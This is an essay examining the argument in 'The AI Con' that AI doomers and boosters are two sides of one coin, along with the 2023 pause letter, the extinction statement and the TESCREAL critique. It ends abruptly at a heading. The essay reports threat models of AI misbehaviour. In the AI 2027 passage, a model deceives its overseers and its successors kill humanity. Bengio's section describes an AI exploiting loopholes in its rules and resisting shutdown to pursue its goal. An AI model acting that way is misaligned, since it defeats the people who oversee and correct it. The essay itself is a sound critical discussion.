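# "The AI Con" on AI doomers and boosters as two sides of the same coin

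## What the book argues about doomers and boosters

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna argue that technology companies sell ordinary automation under a misleading name, and that frightening stories about artificial intelligence help sell it just as hopeful ones do. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. She co-wrote the paper that compared large language models to "stochastic parrots", systems that produce convincing text without understanding it. Hanna is a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In 2022 they heckled a very long blog post by a Google researcher on the streaming site Twitch, in the style of a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction films. They expected to finish in an hour but needed three sessions. More sessions followed,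 leading to a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and then the book. Harper published it in the United States on 13 May 2025, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain on 22 May.

The book's sixth chapter is about doomers and boosters. Doomers, as Bender and Hanna use the word, think that advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Boosters promote AI as the solution to most human problems. Newspapers tend to present the two groups as opponents, which Bender and Hanna think is a mistake.

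The argument in "The AI Con" starts with the word "AI", which the book calls a marketing term. It says sellers attach the word to a product when they profit from the belief that the product resembles a person. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. The book prefers to speak of automation and ask exactly what a system automates, such as bail decisions, face matching, film recommendations, translation or writing text. It accepts that some of these tools are worth having, and names spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans.

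*The AI Con* defines hype as inflating a person, product or technique that customers must buy or invest in at once for fear of missing out. AI hype does this too, but it also draws on an old fantasy about machines with minds. The book counts both the pleasant version of that fantasy (the helpful ship's computer in *Star Trek*) and the nasty one (HAL 9000) as hype, so its definition already covers doom before it begins to argue about it.

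### The question at the Senate forum

The book opens in Washington in late 2023, at the eighth "insight forum" on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The attendees included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, along with civil rights groups, policy institutes and venture capitalists. Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom), which is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and their p(hope). The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent, according to press reports cited in the book.

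Bender and Hanna call p(doom) figures fantasy because no data stand behind them, although the notation makes them look as authoritative as statistics. They suspect the figures appeal to powerful people who want to picture themselves saving humanity while ignoring the people automated systems already hurt. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because facial recognition software had matched his driver's licence photo to footage of somebody else stealing. Three years later, the software misidentified Porcha Woodruff as a car thief, and officers held her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage was visibly not pregnant. Both Williams and Woodruff are Black, like most people known to have suffered a false match. Bender and Hanna suggest that a kind of doom has already come for them, which p(doom)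 does not measure.

The complaint about p(doom) seems half right. When well-informed people give answers from 0 to 90 percent, they can't be using a shared method, and a senator who took the average would learn very little. But p(doom) is a degree of belief rather than a measurement, and people often form such beliefs about unprecedented events because they have to decide how much to spend on preventing them. Anyone who thinks the danger deserves none of the Senate's time is also making an estimate, of zero, and has to defend it like everybody else.

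### The coin

Chapter 6 turns this impatience with doom into an argument. In the central passage, on page 138, Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", with only the faces differing. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote the passage again in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a newsletter post for worried readers, in response to a new wave of alarm. New Lines Magazine had already used the image in a 2023 headline, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, but Bender and Hanna use it to make five separate claims.

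1. Both camps hold the same belief about AI. They think that its development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right".
2. The camps are often the same people. "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", the authors write, in a line that the religion scholar Russell Johnson quotes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Nearly all doomers, they say, consider AI development a net good, and many have built careers on it.
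3. Calling a product deadly advertises its power. On the radio programme KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that a system "so powerful, it's going to kill us all" is, whatever else it may be, a very powerful system. Johnson's own example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Alexa+, Amazon's assistant, kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, in order to sell Alexa+.
4. Talk of doom draws attention from present harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake abuse and worse jobs. One sympathetic reader, Wink (2026), in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, takes this as the book's main lesson.
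5. The evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin", and the authors would "say even nonexistent" (page 156).

The strongest version of this argument holds even if nobody lies or conspires. Suppose a researcher is honestly afraid of what her company is building. An investor takes her fear as a technical forecast that the company can build something enormous, and buys in. A senator spends the afternoon on extinction instead of facial recognition. The company benefits from both reactions. Bender and Hanna accept that some of the people who sign public warnings are sincere, but accuse others of running the con knowingly. They likewise say that some salesmen seem to believe their own marketing, which they think makes no difference as long as it sells.

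The idea that alarm can work as promotion is older than the book. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the name "criti-hype" for criticism that needs the hype it attacks and also feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on how to regulate AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, gives an example from the drafting of the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts treated emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings, as a tool of mass emotional manipulation, which credited it with powers it may not have. Campaigners shifted the text back toward the harm that emotion AI does when it works badly. In the paper's wider discussion, that includes harm to job applicants and to suspects in criminal investigations. The writer Cory Doctorow applies Vinsel's term to AI safety in his newsletter, Pluralistic, arguing that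 critics who accept that the software is about to become self-aware have accepted the sales pitch.

The charges of advertising and distraction both depend on the evidence for doom being about as thin as *The AI Con* says it is. If the evidence were good, a warning would be worth giving even if it also raised a company's share price, just as a label saying that a medicine can kill is worth printing even if some customers conclude that the medicine must be strong. Attention to extinction would also hardly be a distraction. Readers can check what doomers believe and who employs them without settling how good the evidence is.

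### Do doomers think AI is inevitable?

Doomers and boosters do share much of the belief on page 138. Someone who fears that AI will overpower humanity must think that AI can become powerful and act on its own, and most boosters think so too. Bender put the argument slightly differently on KQED. She said that both camps hold that AI is imminent and inevitable, and that they end up with "the same position with just a different twist at the end", the twist being whether everybody dies.

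Molly White had made a similar charge about inevitability before the book, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She described effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, as believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. White wrote that effective altruists want it to come slowly but still push to build it.

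Bender and Hanna argue that even work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, assumes that AI development is inevitable. They reject that assumption. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review by the blogger benthams, quotes their reasons: present systems do not work for or help most people on earth, "AI" has no precise definition, no solid evidence shows that today's research is on a path to such an undefined goal, and tools of mass automation are socially undesirable anyway.

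The objection fails logically. benthams replies that one can think bioweapons entirely avoidable and still want a plan in case somebody develops them. The same goes for fire drills. Some of the listed reasons also don't bear on inevitability, since something undesirable can still happen, and engineers have built plenty of things before anyone agreed on a definition. Only the point about the path of research counts directly against inevitability. That point is empirical, and the two sides read the evidence quite differently.

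The objection does have some merit as a description of developers' habits, though. Johnson observes that fear of extinction seldom makes developers reluctant to develop AI. They expect AGI in any case, so the fear persuades them to spend more to make sure it turns out well and ends up in the right hands, meaning their own. A company that reasons this way treats the danger of its product as a reason to build it first, because it believes AGI is inevitable. Bender and Hanna have described this pattern accurately, but they have not shown that everyone who works on alignment, or fears its failure, reasons like that.

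Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are as clear an example of doomers as any, but they do not think artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, is inevitable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now runs. In 2025 they published a book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, from Ethics Unwrapped, summarizes their proposal as delaying the creation of superintelligence anywhere in the world until somebody has guaranteed its alignment. They tell their readers that humanity "could still decide not to build it".

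Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that the title of their book leaves out a phrase. According to Torres, they mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence *in the near future*. Torres argues that they badly want it built later, because they expect a controllable superintelligence to bring immortality and the settlement of space. As evidence, Torres cites a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, where the institute writes that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that it wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

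This is a strong point, because it shows that even the most extreme doomers accept page 138's claim that the outcome will be beneficial if people play their cards right, which a reader of their book might well not guess. Torres also links this hope to a family of techno-utopian ideologies known by the acronym TESCREAL. But the footnote doesn't support "inevitable". If anything, it counts against the word, since nobody calls it tragic to miss something that is bound to happen. "Someday" is also a poor basis for a sales pitch, because a company that needs to earn back the cost of its data centres this decade gains nothing from a product that governments forbid until someone solves a research problem that may be unsolvable.

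Torres's own view is a further difficulty for the coin, and an awkward one, because Bender and her co-authors recommend Torres's work in the same newsletter post that repeats page 138. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone. Torres differs from them in thinking that control is impossible and believing that nobody is close to building such a machine, and concludes that it should be permanently banned. Torres therefore expects doom if the machine ever arrives, but thinks this is avoidable, and expects no benefit from the machine however it is handled. Torres is arguably a doomer by the book's own definition, but fits neither side of the coin.

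### Are they the same people?

Many careers in the field support the claim that doomers and boosters are often the same people. At Schumer's forum, people from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed whether their own line of work would cause human extinction. However, Hanna chose a poor example on KQED when she cited *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that five authors led by Daniel Kokotajlo published online in April 2025. In it, an imaginary company called OpenBrain develops AI systems that become good enough at AI research to speed up the creation of their successors. By autumn 2027, the company's researchers suspect that the newest model is deceiving them, and the reader chooses between two endings. In one, an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the model, and a few years later the model's successors wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain brings in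 outside experts, who isolate copies of the model, question each one and catch them in contradictory lies. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Bender (2025) regards the scenario as disguised fiction that is aimed at policymakers and builds on a world earlier futurists imagined.

Hanna told KQED that "the lead author of this works at OpenAI", referring to the AI 2027 scenario, but Kokotajlo had already left the company. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025), an interview from the day the scenario came out, says he resigned in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, and risked millions in equity in order to speak about safety. Lawfare also calls him a former OpenAI researcher, now executive director of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Hanna could have known this, because when Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, criticised the scenario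 on their podcast months earlier, Bender read out his biography, which begins "Former OpenAI researcher". KQED's transcript is machine-made, so "works" may be a mishearing of "worked". Even so, Hanna's next remark is about people on alignment "who are in these industries", and the example was meant to show that such people do not oppose building AI. Kokotajlo is an odd example of this, since he left an AI company over safety at financial risk to himself.

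A weaker version of the argument holds up, which is that doomers may still share most of the boosters' assumptions. In the LessWrong exchange *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, one commenter raises Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI. Another replies that leaving proves at least one serious disagreement with the company but tells us little about the rest of his beliefs, so he could still share most of its assumptions. That is fair, and Bender and Hanna made much the same observation on the podcast when they noted how few steps separate the scenario's writers from mainstream AI research. The scenario's two endings also fit page 138, with catastrophe if people choose badly and something better if they choose well. But *AI 2027* says that its writers hope the story does not come true, and that events could go up to five times faster or slower than their central guess. Even if the forecast is worthless,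 it is still a forecast of something they want to prevent.

In the same podcast episode, Hanna mentions posters near a coffee shop in Oakland with the slogan "stop AI". She explains that the people behind them fear extinction and hold protests attended by about ten "nerds". This is awkward for the claim that doomers and boosters are two sides of the same coin, because it shows she knew of doomers who want AI development to stop and who presumably have no equity in AI companies.

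Since then, the people counted as doomers have become a more mixed group. In May 2026 Bender and Hanna devoted an episode to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had held a panel on "the existential threat of AI", and lamented his slide into "the doomer space". The newsletter of September 2026 criticizes coalitions that stretch from Steve Bannon to Sanders, and says that policymakers have fallen for Big Tech's narrative. By November the podcast's notes were warning Democrats against both the technology industry and "AI safety" grifters. But Sanders is not a booster. Bender and Hanna say such people have been fooled, which is a different claim from saying that they belong to the industry, and it depends entirely on the danger not being real.

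The book's argument treats sharing a premise as sharing a position. Oil companies and climate campaigners agree that a great deal of oil remains underground, but no one concludes that they are on the same side. A person's position depends on what they expect to follow from the premise and whether they welcome it, and even people with the same position may want different laws. Doomers and boosters can be real enemies, at least on policy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded an automation company, respond to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They attack Yudkowsky and Soares, chiefly for failing to give evidence, which is very nearly the complaint on page 156 of *The AI Con*. If one common premise were enough to group two parties together, Bender and Hanna would belong with a company that exists to automate people's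 jobs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has challenged AI hype for years, offers a version of the argument that avoids this problem. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that doomers who kept announcing that AGI was near wanted to slow the technology down but only accelerated it. On his account, they are sincere and disagree with the boosters about nearly everything that matters, but have given them free publicity.

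## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

Many people signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023, and looking at who signed is a way to check whether doomers mean what they say. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna discuss the signatories and single out three who they think were after money.

### What the two documents asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to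 audit. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it did not want to ban all AI research or systems already on the market.

The letter's longer-term demands include new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The institute gave equally mixed reasons, asking whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", automate even fulfilling jobs, or let machines flood them with propaganda. It ended by looking forward to a "long AI summer" whose benefits everybody enjoys, which is close to the hope that Bender and Hanna find in both doomers and boosters.

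Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, as did Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype. Pranksters added the names of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the institute then started to verify new names. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

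The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no law, deadline or pause. The center said that people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would let experts see how many others shared those worries.

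Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers on the day of release. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter. Following the letter would have meant interrupting a company's most important project, but its chief executive could sign the extinction statement without changing the company's work.

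### Hinton's and Bengio's case

Hinton and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and today's AI systems build on their work on neural networks. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023. Brown reported for MIT Sloan that Hinton had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

Hinton argues that computers can share what they learn much faster than people can. Many copies of one neural network can study different data at once and pool the results by exchanging trillions of numbers, while people pass on knowledge through language, at a few bits per second. A network can therefore learn from the whole internet, which nobody could read in a lifetime. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, Hinton said that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent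 than people, but "I think they soon may be". He also feared that bad actors would use them to manipulate elections. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* adds the worry that the commercial rewards of the AI boom would outweigh any incentive to limit the damage.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he would really like somebody to convince him there is no need to worry. Before ChatGPT, he thought superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but by 2023 his 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 20 years. He thinks an AI system could be dangerous without beating people at everything. If it were good enough with words, it could persuade or pay people to act for it, and organized criminals might never learn who had hired them.

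Bengio thinks the hard part is getting such a system to do what people want. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he imagines engineers who give an AI a goal and a rough description, in ordinary language, of what it must not do. If the AI can't easily reach the goal within these rules, it will tend to find a reading of them that permits what their writers meant to forbid, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes in a tax code. Bengio adds that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so even a harmless-looking goal could give it a reason to resist being shut down.

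To turn these worries into a number, Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and its regulations do not change:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, somebody instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
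- *D*: given *A* and either *B* or *C*, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. Someone who answers 50 percent to all four questions gets a risk of about 19 percent. Someone who gives 10 percent to *A*, 90 percent to *D*, and 50 percent to the other two gets less than 1 percent. This only partly answers Bender and Hanna's complaint about p(doom), since four guesses are based on no more data than one. But the four answers do show where two people disagree, which a single p(doom) doesn't.

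Bengio is concerned about present harms as well as catastrophe. His FAQ begins with discrimination and the concentration of power, and he wants regulation to cover these along with catastrophic risks.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work cited in the pause letter is "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticized the letter on 31 March, three days after its release. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, which their own paper had proposed. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*) and drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They traced this to longtermism, an ideology they consider dangerous.

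They said the letter ignored three harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data to enrich a few companies, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression and pollute the information people rely on, and the concentration of power. They also rejected the claim that society must "adapt" to whatever the companies build. They see the race toward bigger models as a series of decisions made for profit, so people can decide more than how fast it goes.

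Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that focused mostly on transparency and responsibility. Companies would have to always make clear when media is synthetic, document and disclose their training data and model designs, make their tools safe, and answer for what those tools produce. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make the big decisions, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies take, and workers traumatized by filtering AI output.

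The reply understates how much the letter says about the present. The institute mentioned propaganda and the power of tech leaders, and it asked for liability, which is close to what the reply demands. However, it said nothing about the workers or the data. The two programmes overlap enough that a legislator could have adopted most of both. They differ mainly over the pause and over whether there is any digital mind to fear.

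Max Tegmark, the institute's president, responded to the complaint about the citation by saying that citing someone only implies that they endorse the particular sentence. This doesn't help him much, because the sentence in question says that research has shown the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase the authors had objected to. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, also disliked how the institute had used her work. Her paper argues that present-day AI already makes existential risks worse, for example by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that.

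### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its competitors kept building larger models too.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signers of the letter, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to attract the attention of regulators and the public, or to help developers who wanted to slow down but feared their competitors. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down a little but admitted that nobody could know.

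In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The condition about public support partly meets the demand by Gebru and colleagues that people outside the industry should have a say.

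### Who was running a con?

Bender and Hanna do not think all the signers were sincere. In a passage that Religion News Service quotes, they say that for the insincere ones, signing is "a running of the con", because talk of danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". They say that Musk and Altman wanted big investments in their own AI ventures, and that people like Malo Bourgon wanted funding for their research centres. Bender and Hanna had already argued in Scientific American in August 2023 that talk of existential risk misdirects regulators, and that the public should not fall for it.

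Altman fits the accusation best. In the pause letter, the institute quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and replied, "That point is now." Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Two months later he signed the extinction statement, which did not commit him to anything. A con man would do this, but so would someone who sincerely fears AI and trusts himself to build it more than he trusts anyone else. His signature is therefore poor evidence both for the danger and for the con.

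Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor to the institute that organized the letter, giving about $4.2 million in 2021. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and called the idea that he wanted to slow his competitors "quite hilarious". That motive is plausible, since a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI still while a newcomer caught up. But it differs from the motive in the book, which is to impress investors. Talk of danger could do that without a pause, whereas slowing a rival requires the pause to happen. Musk was also both worried about AI and trying to build it long before xAI. In 2015 he gave the institute $10 million and helped to found OpenAI.

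Hinton doesn't fit the book's account at all. He said on Twitter that he left Google to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). His sacrifice was not enormous, since he was 75, considered himself too old for technical work, and thought Google had behaved responsibly. But he gave up a position in the industry before signing the statement, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to attract investment. When Bengio warned about AI, he also criticized his own past conduct. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research.

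Bourgon is a harder case. His institute, Yudkowsky's MIRI, needs donors who think its cause is important, as other non-profits do, and frightening people about AI may well help with that. But MIRI campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so Bourgon is hardly promoting a product. Needing to raise money is also very weak evidence of fraud. Hanna's institute needs funders who care about the present harms of AI, and that is no reason to think she made up the wrongful arrests.

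Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec heard from were not running a con, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. The signers worried about misinformation, phishing, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power, which are similar to Bender's own concerns. The sample is small, and people who were running a con would presumably not tell two MIT students about it. Still, the interviews make it hard to treat the letter as a petition about extinction, because many signers had other concerns in mind. The extinction statement leaves much less room for such differences because it is only one sentence long.

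Wendy M. Grossman, a technology writer who later reviewed *The AI Con* favourably, reacted to the letter by asking why its signers, largely the people inventing the technology, didn't just stop. That is a good question for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who signed the extinction statement and ran the companies, but less so for Vardi, who wasn't training a frontier model.

Even a signer with a bad motive may be saying something true. A roofer who says that your roof is about to collapse stands to gain from the repair, which is a reason to get a second opinion, but the roof may still be about to collapse. A speaker's interest matters when listeners have to take the claim on trust. Meta also had an interest, since it was giving its models away and strict controls would have hurt it. If an interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to conclude both that AI is safe, because of Altman's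 interest, and that it is dangerous, because of Meta's.

A sensible reader might therefore ignore every signer who worked for an AI company. The extinction statement would still have Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the climate scientist Alan Robock, among many others. They could all be mistaken, and expertise in climate or cryptography doesn't make someone an authority on superintelligence. But to show that they are mistaken, a critic has to find a fault in the argument, for instance by explaining why one of Bengio's four probabilities should be close to zero or, in the case of *D*, close to one. Bender and Hanna offer this kind of objection when they say that the evidence for doom is thin, and its strength doesn't depend on Altman's motives.

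## Effective altruism, longtermism and the TESCREAL label

Bender and Hanna also think that clever people believe in doom, on what they consider thin evidence, because of a few philosophical movements, chiefly effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Bender and Hanna argue that it descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and that it discounts the suffering of people alive today for the sake of hypothetical people in the far future. *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, a summary of their book, calls these movements "eugenicist in their origins and implications".

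### The seven ideologies

Much of this theory matches a paper that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the journal First Monday in 2024, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the institute where Hanna works. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Their acronym joins seven ideologies:

- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically, for instance by living indefinitely.
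- **Extropianism**: the first organized transhumanist movement, which gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**: a transhumanism that centres on the "singularity", usually the moment when an AI starts to improve itself and soon leaves humans far behind.
- **Cosmism**: in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the hope of settling space and re-engineering the universe itself.
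- **Rationalism**: the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**, the two that most concern Bender and Hanna.

Torres explained at a 2023 live event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as a way to save space, because the same people's affiliations had to be listed repeatedly in the draft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

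Bender and Hanna rely on the theory more than on the label. Their summary of the book names only effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, and the passages that reviewers quote from chapter 6 do not contain the acronym. In an interview about the book on the linguistics podcast The Vocal Fries, however, Hanna brought up TESCREAL and dismissed it as "nonsense". Bender called the paper "essential reading" and said she often recommends it to students who are excited about AI.

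*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sets out Gebru and Torres's evidence for treating seven ideologies as one bundle. The same people, including Musk and Altman, are associated with several of the ideologies, which promise paradise and warn of apocalypse. Their followers are preoccupied with IQ, and some have supported the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. A small group of current and former billionaires, among them Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen, has put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

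The best-known reply comes from Ozy Brennan in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label picks out something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it has blood on their hands, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. Brennan's objection is that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. (Brennan also points out that without cosmism the letters would spell REALEST.)

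Brennan is right about this, and Gebru's own remarks support him. At the Truthdig event she said that neither Hinton nor Bengio had been in the TESCREAL bundle. She attributed Bengio's change of mind to a talk with Max Tegmark and compared the whole outlook to a secular religion. But Bengio has published his reasons, and a reader can assess them without knowing whom he talked to. The label describes a social world fairly well, but it doesn't explain why two of the most prominent doomers came to their view from outside that world, and it can't show that they are wrong.

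### Does it matter where longtermism came from?

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, in the wake of Darwin. Its followers encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have children and prevented others from doing so, expecting results only after many generations. The second began when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. According to Torres, some first-wave eugenicists, including the biologist Julian Huxley, asked why they should stop at the best possible human when they could create something better than human. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and notes that Huxley led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres conclude that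 much of the drive to build AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

*The AI Con*, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Best Of Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"* (2026), recounts that Stanford's first president recruited eugenicists as professors. One was Lewis Terman, who adapted Alfred Binet's test for schoolchildren into an IQ test that put white people at the top. This shameful history is relevant to an industry that constantly talks about ranking intelligence, but less so to longtermism, whose best-known philosophers worked at Oxford.

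According to benthams, the only evidence the book gives for the eugenic origins of longtermism in particular is that Huxley coined "transhumanism". He replies that a eugenicist also founded Planned Parenthood, and that this is little evidence of whether it is a good institution. He could have used an example closer to the book's subject. Galton, another eugenicist, invented statistical correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in facial recognition use methods that he and his followers developed, and nobody thinks this discredits their results.

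The origin of longtermism doesn't settle whether it is true. The critics' best answer is that history can still shape what a movement values and who funds it. The philosopher Alice Crary makes this case in detail in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). She argues that longtermism came before effective altruism, contrary to the usual story that Oxford philosophers founded effective altruism to fight poverty and later extended their concern to the future. Bostrom joined an Extropian email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Yudkowsky wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave the movement that name. Crary says Ord and MacAskill's popular books on longtermism never mention transhumanism.

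This history influenced Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe. Grba (2025) explains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom included any failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. A nuclear holocaust qualifies, but so does a future in which everybody lives sustainably and as equals without much new technology. Few people would put those two in the same category unless they already hoped for a posthuman future. This argument is much better than the one about Huxley because it identifies an inherited value within the theory itself, which readers can examine and reject. Those who reject it can still oppose extinction, though, without wanting to become posthuman.

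Crary also examines longtermism's funding. Musk called one of Bostrom's papers "likely the most important paper ever written", and technology billionaires fund many of the institutes that study such ideas. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021. Such gifts surely help explain why longtermism has institutes and best-selling books while other moral theories are discussed mainly in seminars. But the same institute organized the pause letter and now calls for a ban on superintelligence, so its donors are hardly paying to promote AGI.

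*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the TESCREAL analysis to anti-Blackness and argues that the "humanity" AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and other marginalized people. It takes its history from Gebru and Torres, so it isn't independent evidence of a link with eugenics. Critics do have some grounds for a separate concern about whom longtermists value. Bender told The Vocal Fries that somebody, perhaps Bostrom, had written that a child in a rich country is more likely to contribute to the singularity, so the welfare of people elsewhere matters less. She may have been thinking of Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country could matter more because of its wider effects on the future. That conclusion is ugly, and it is a good reason to examine the reasoning behind it closely.

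### A hundred million expected lives

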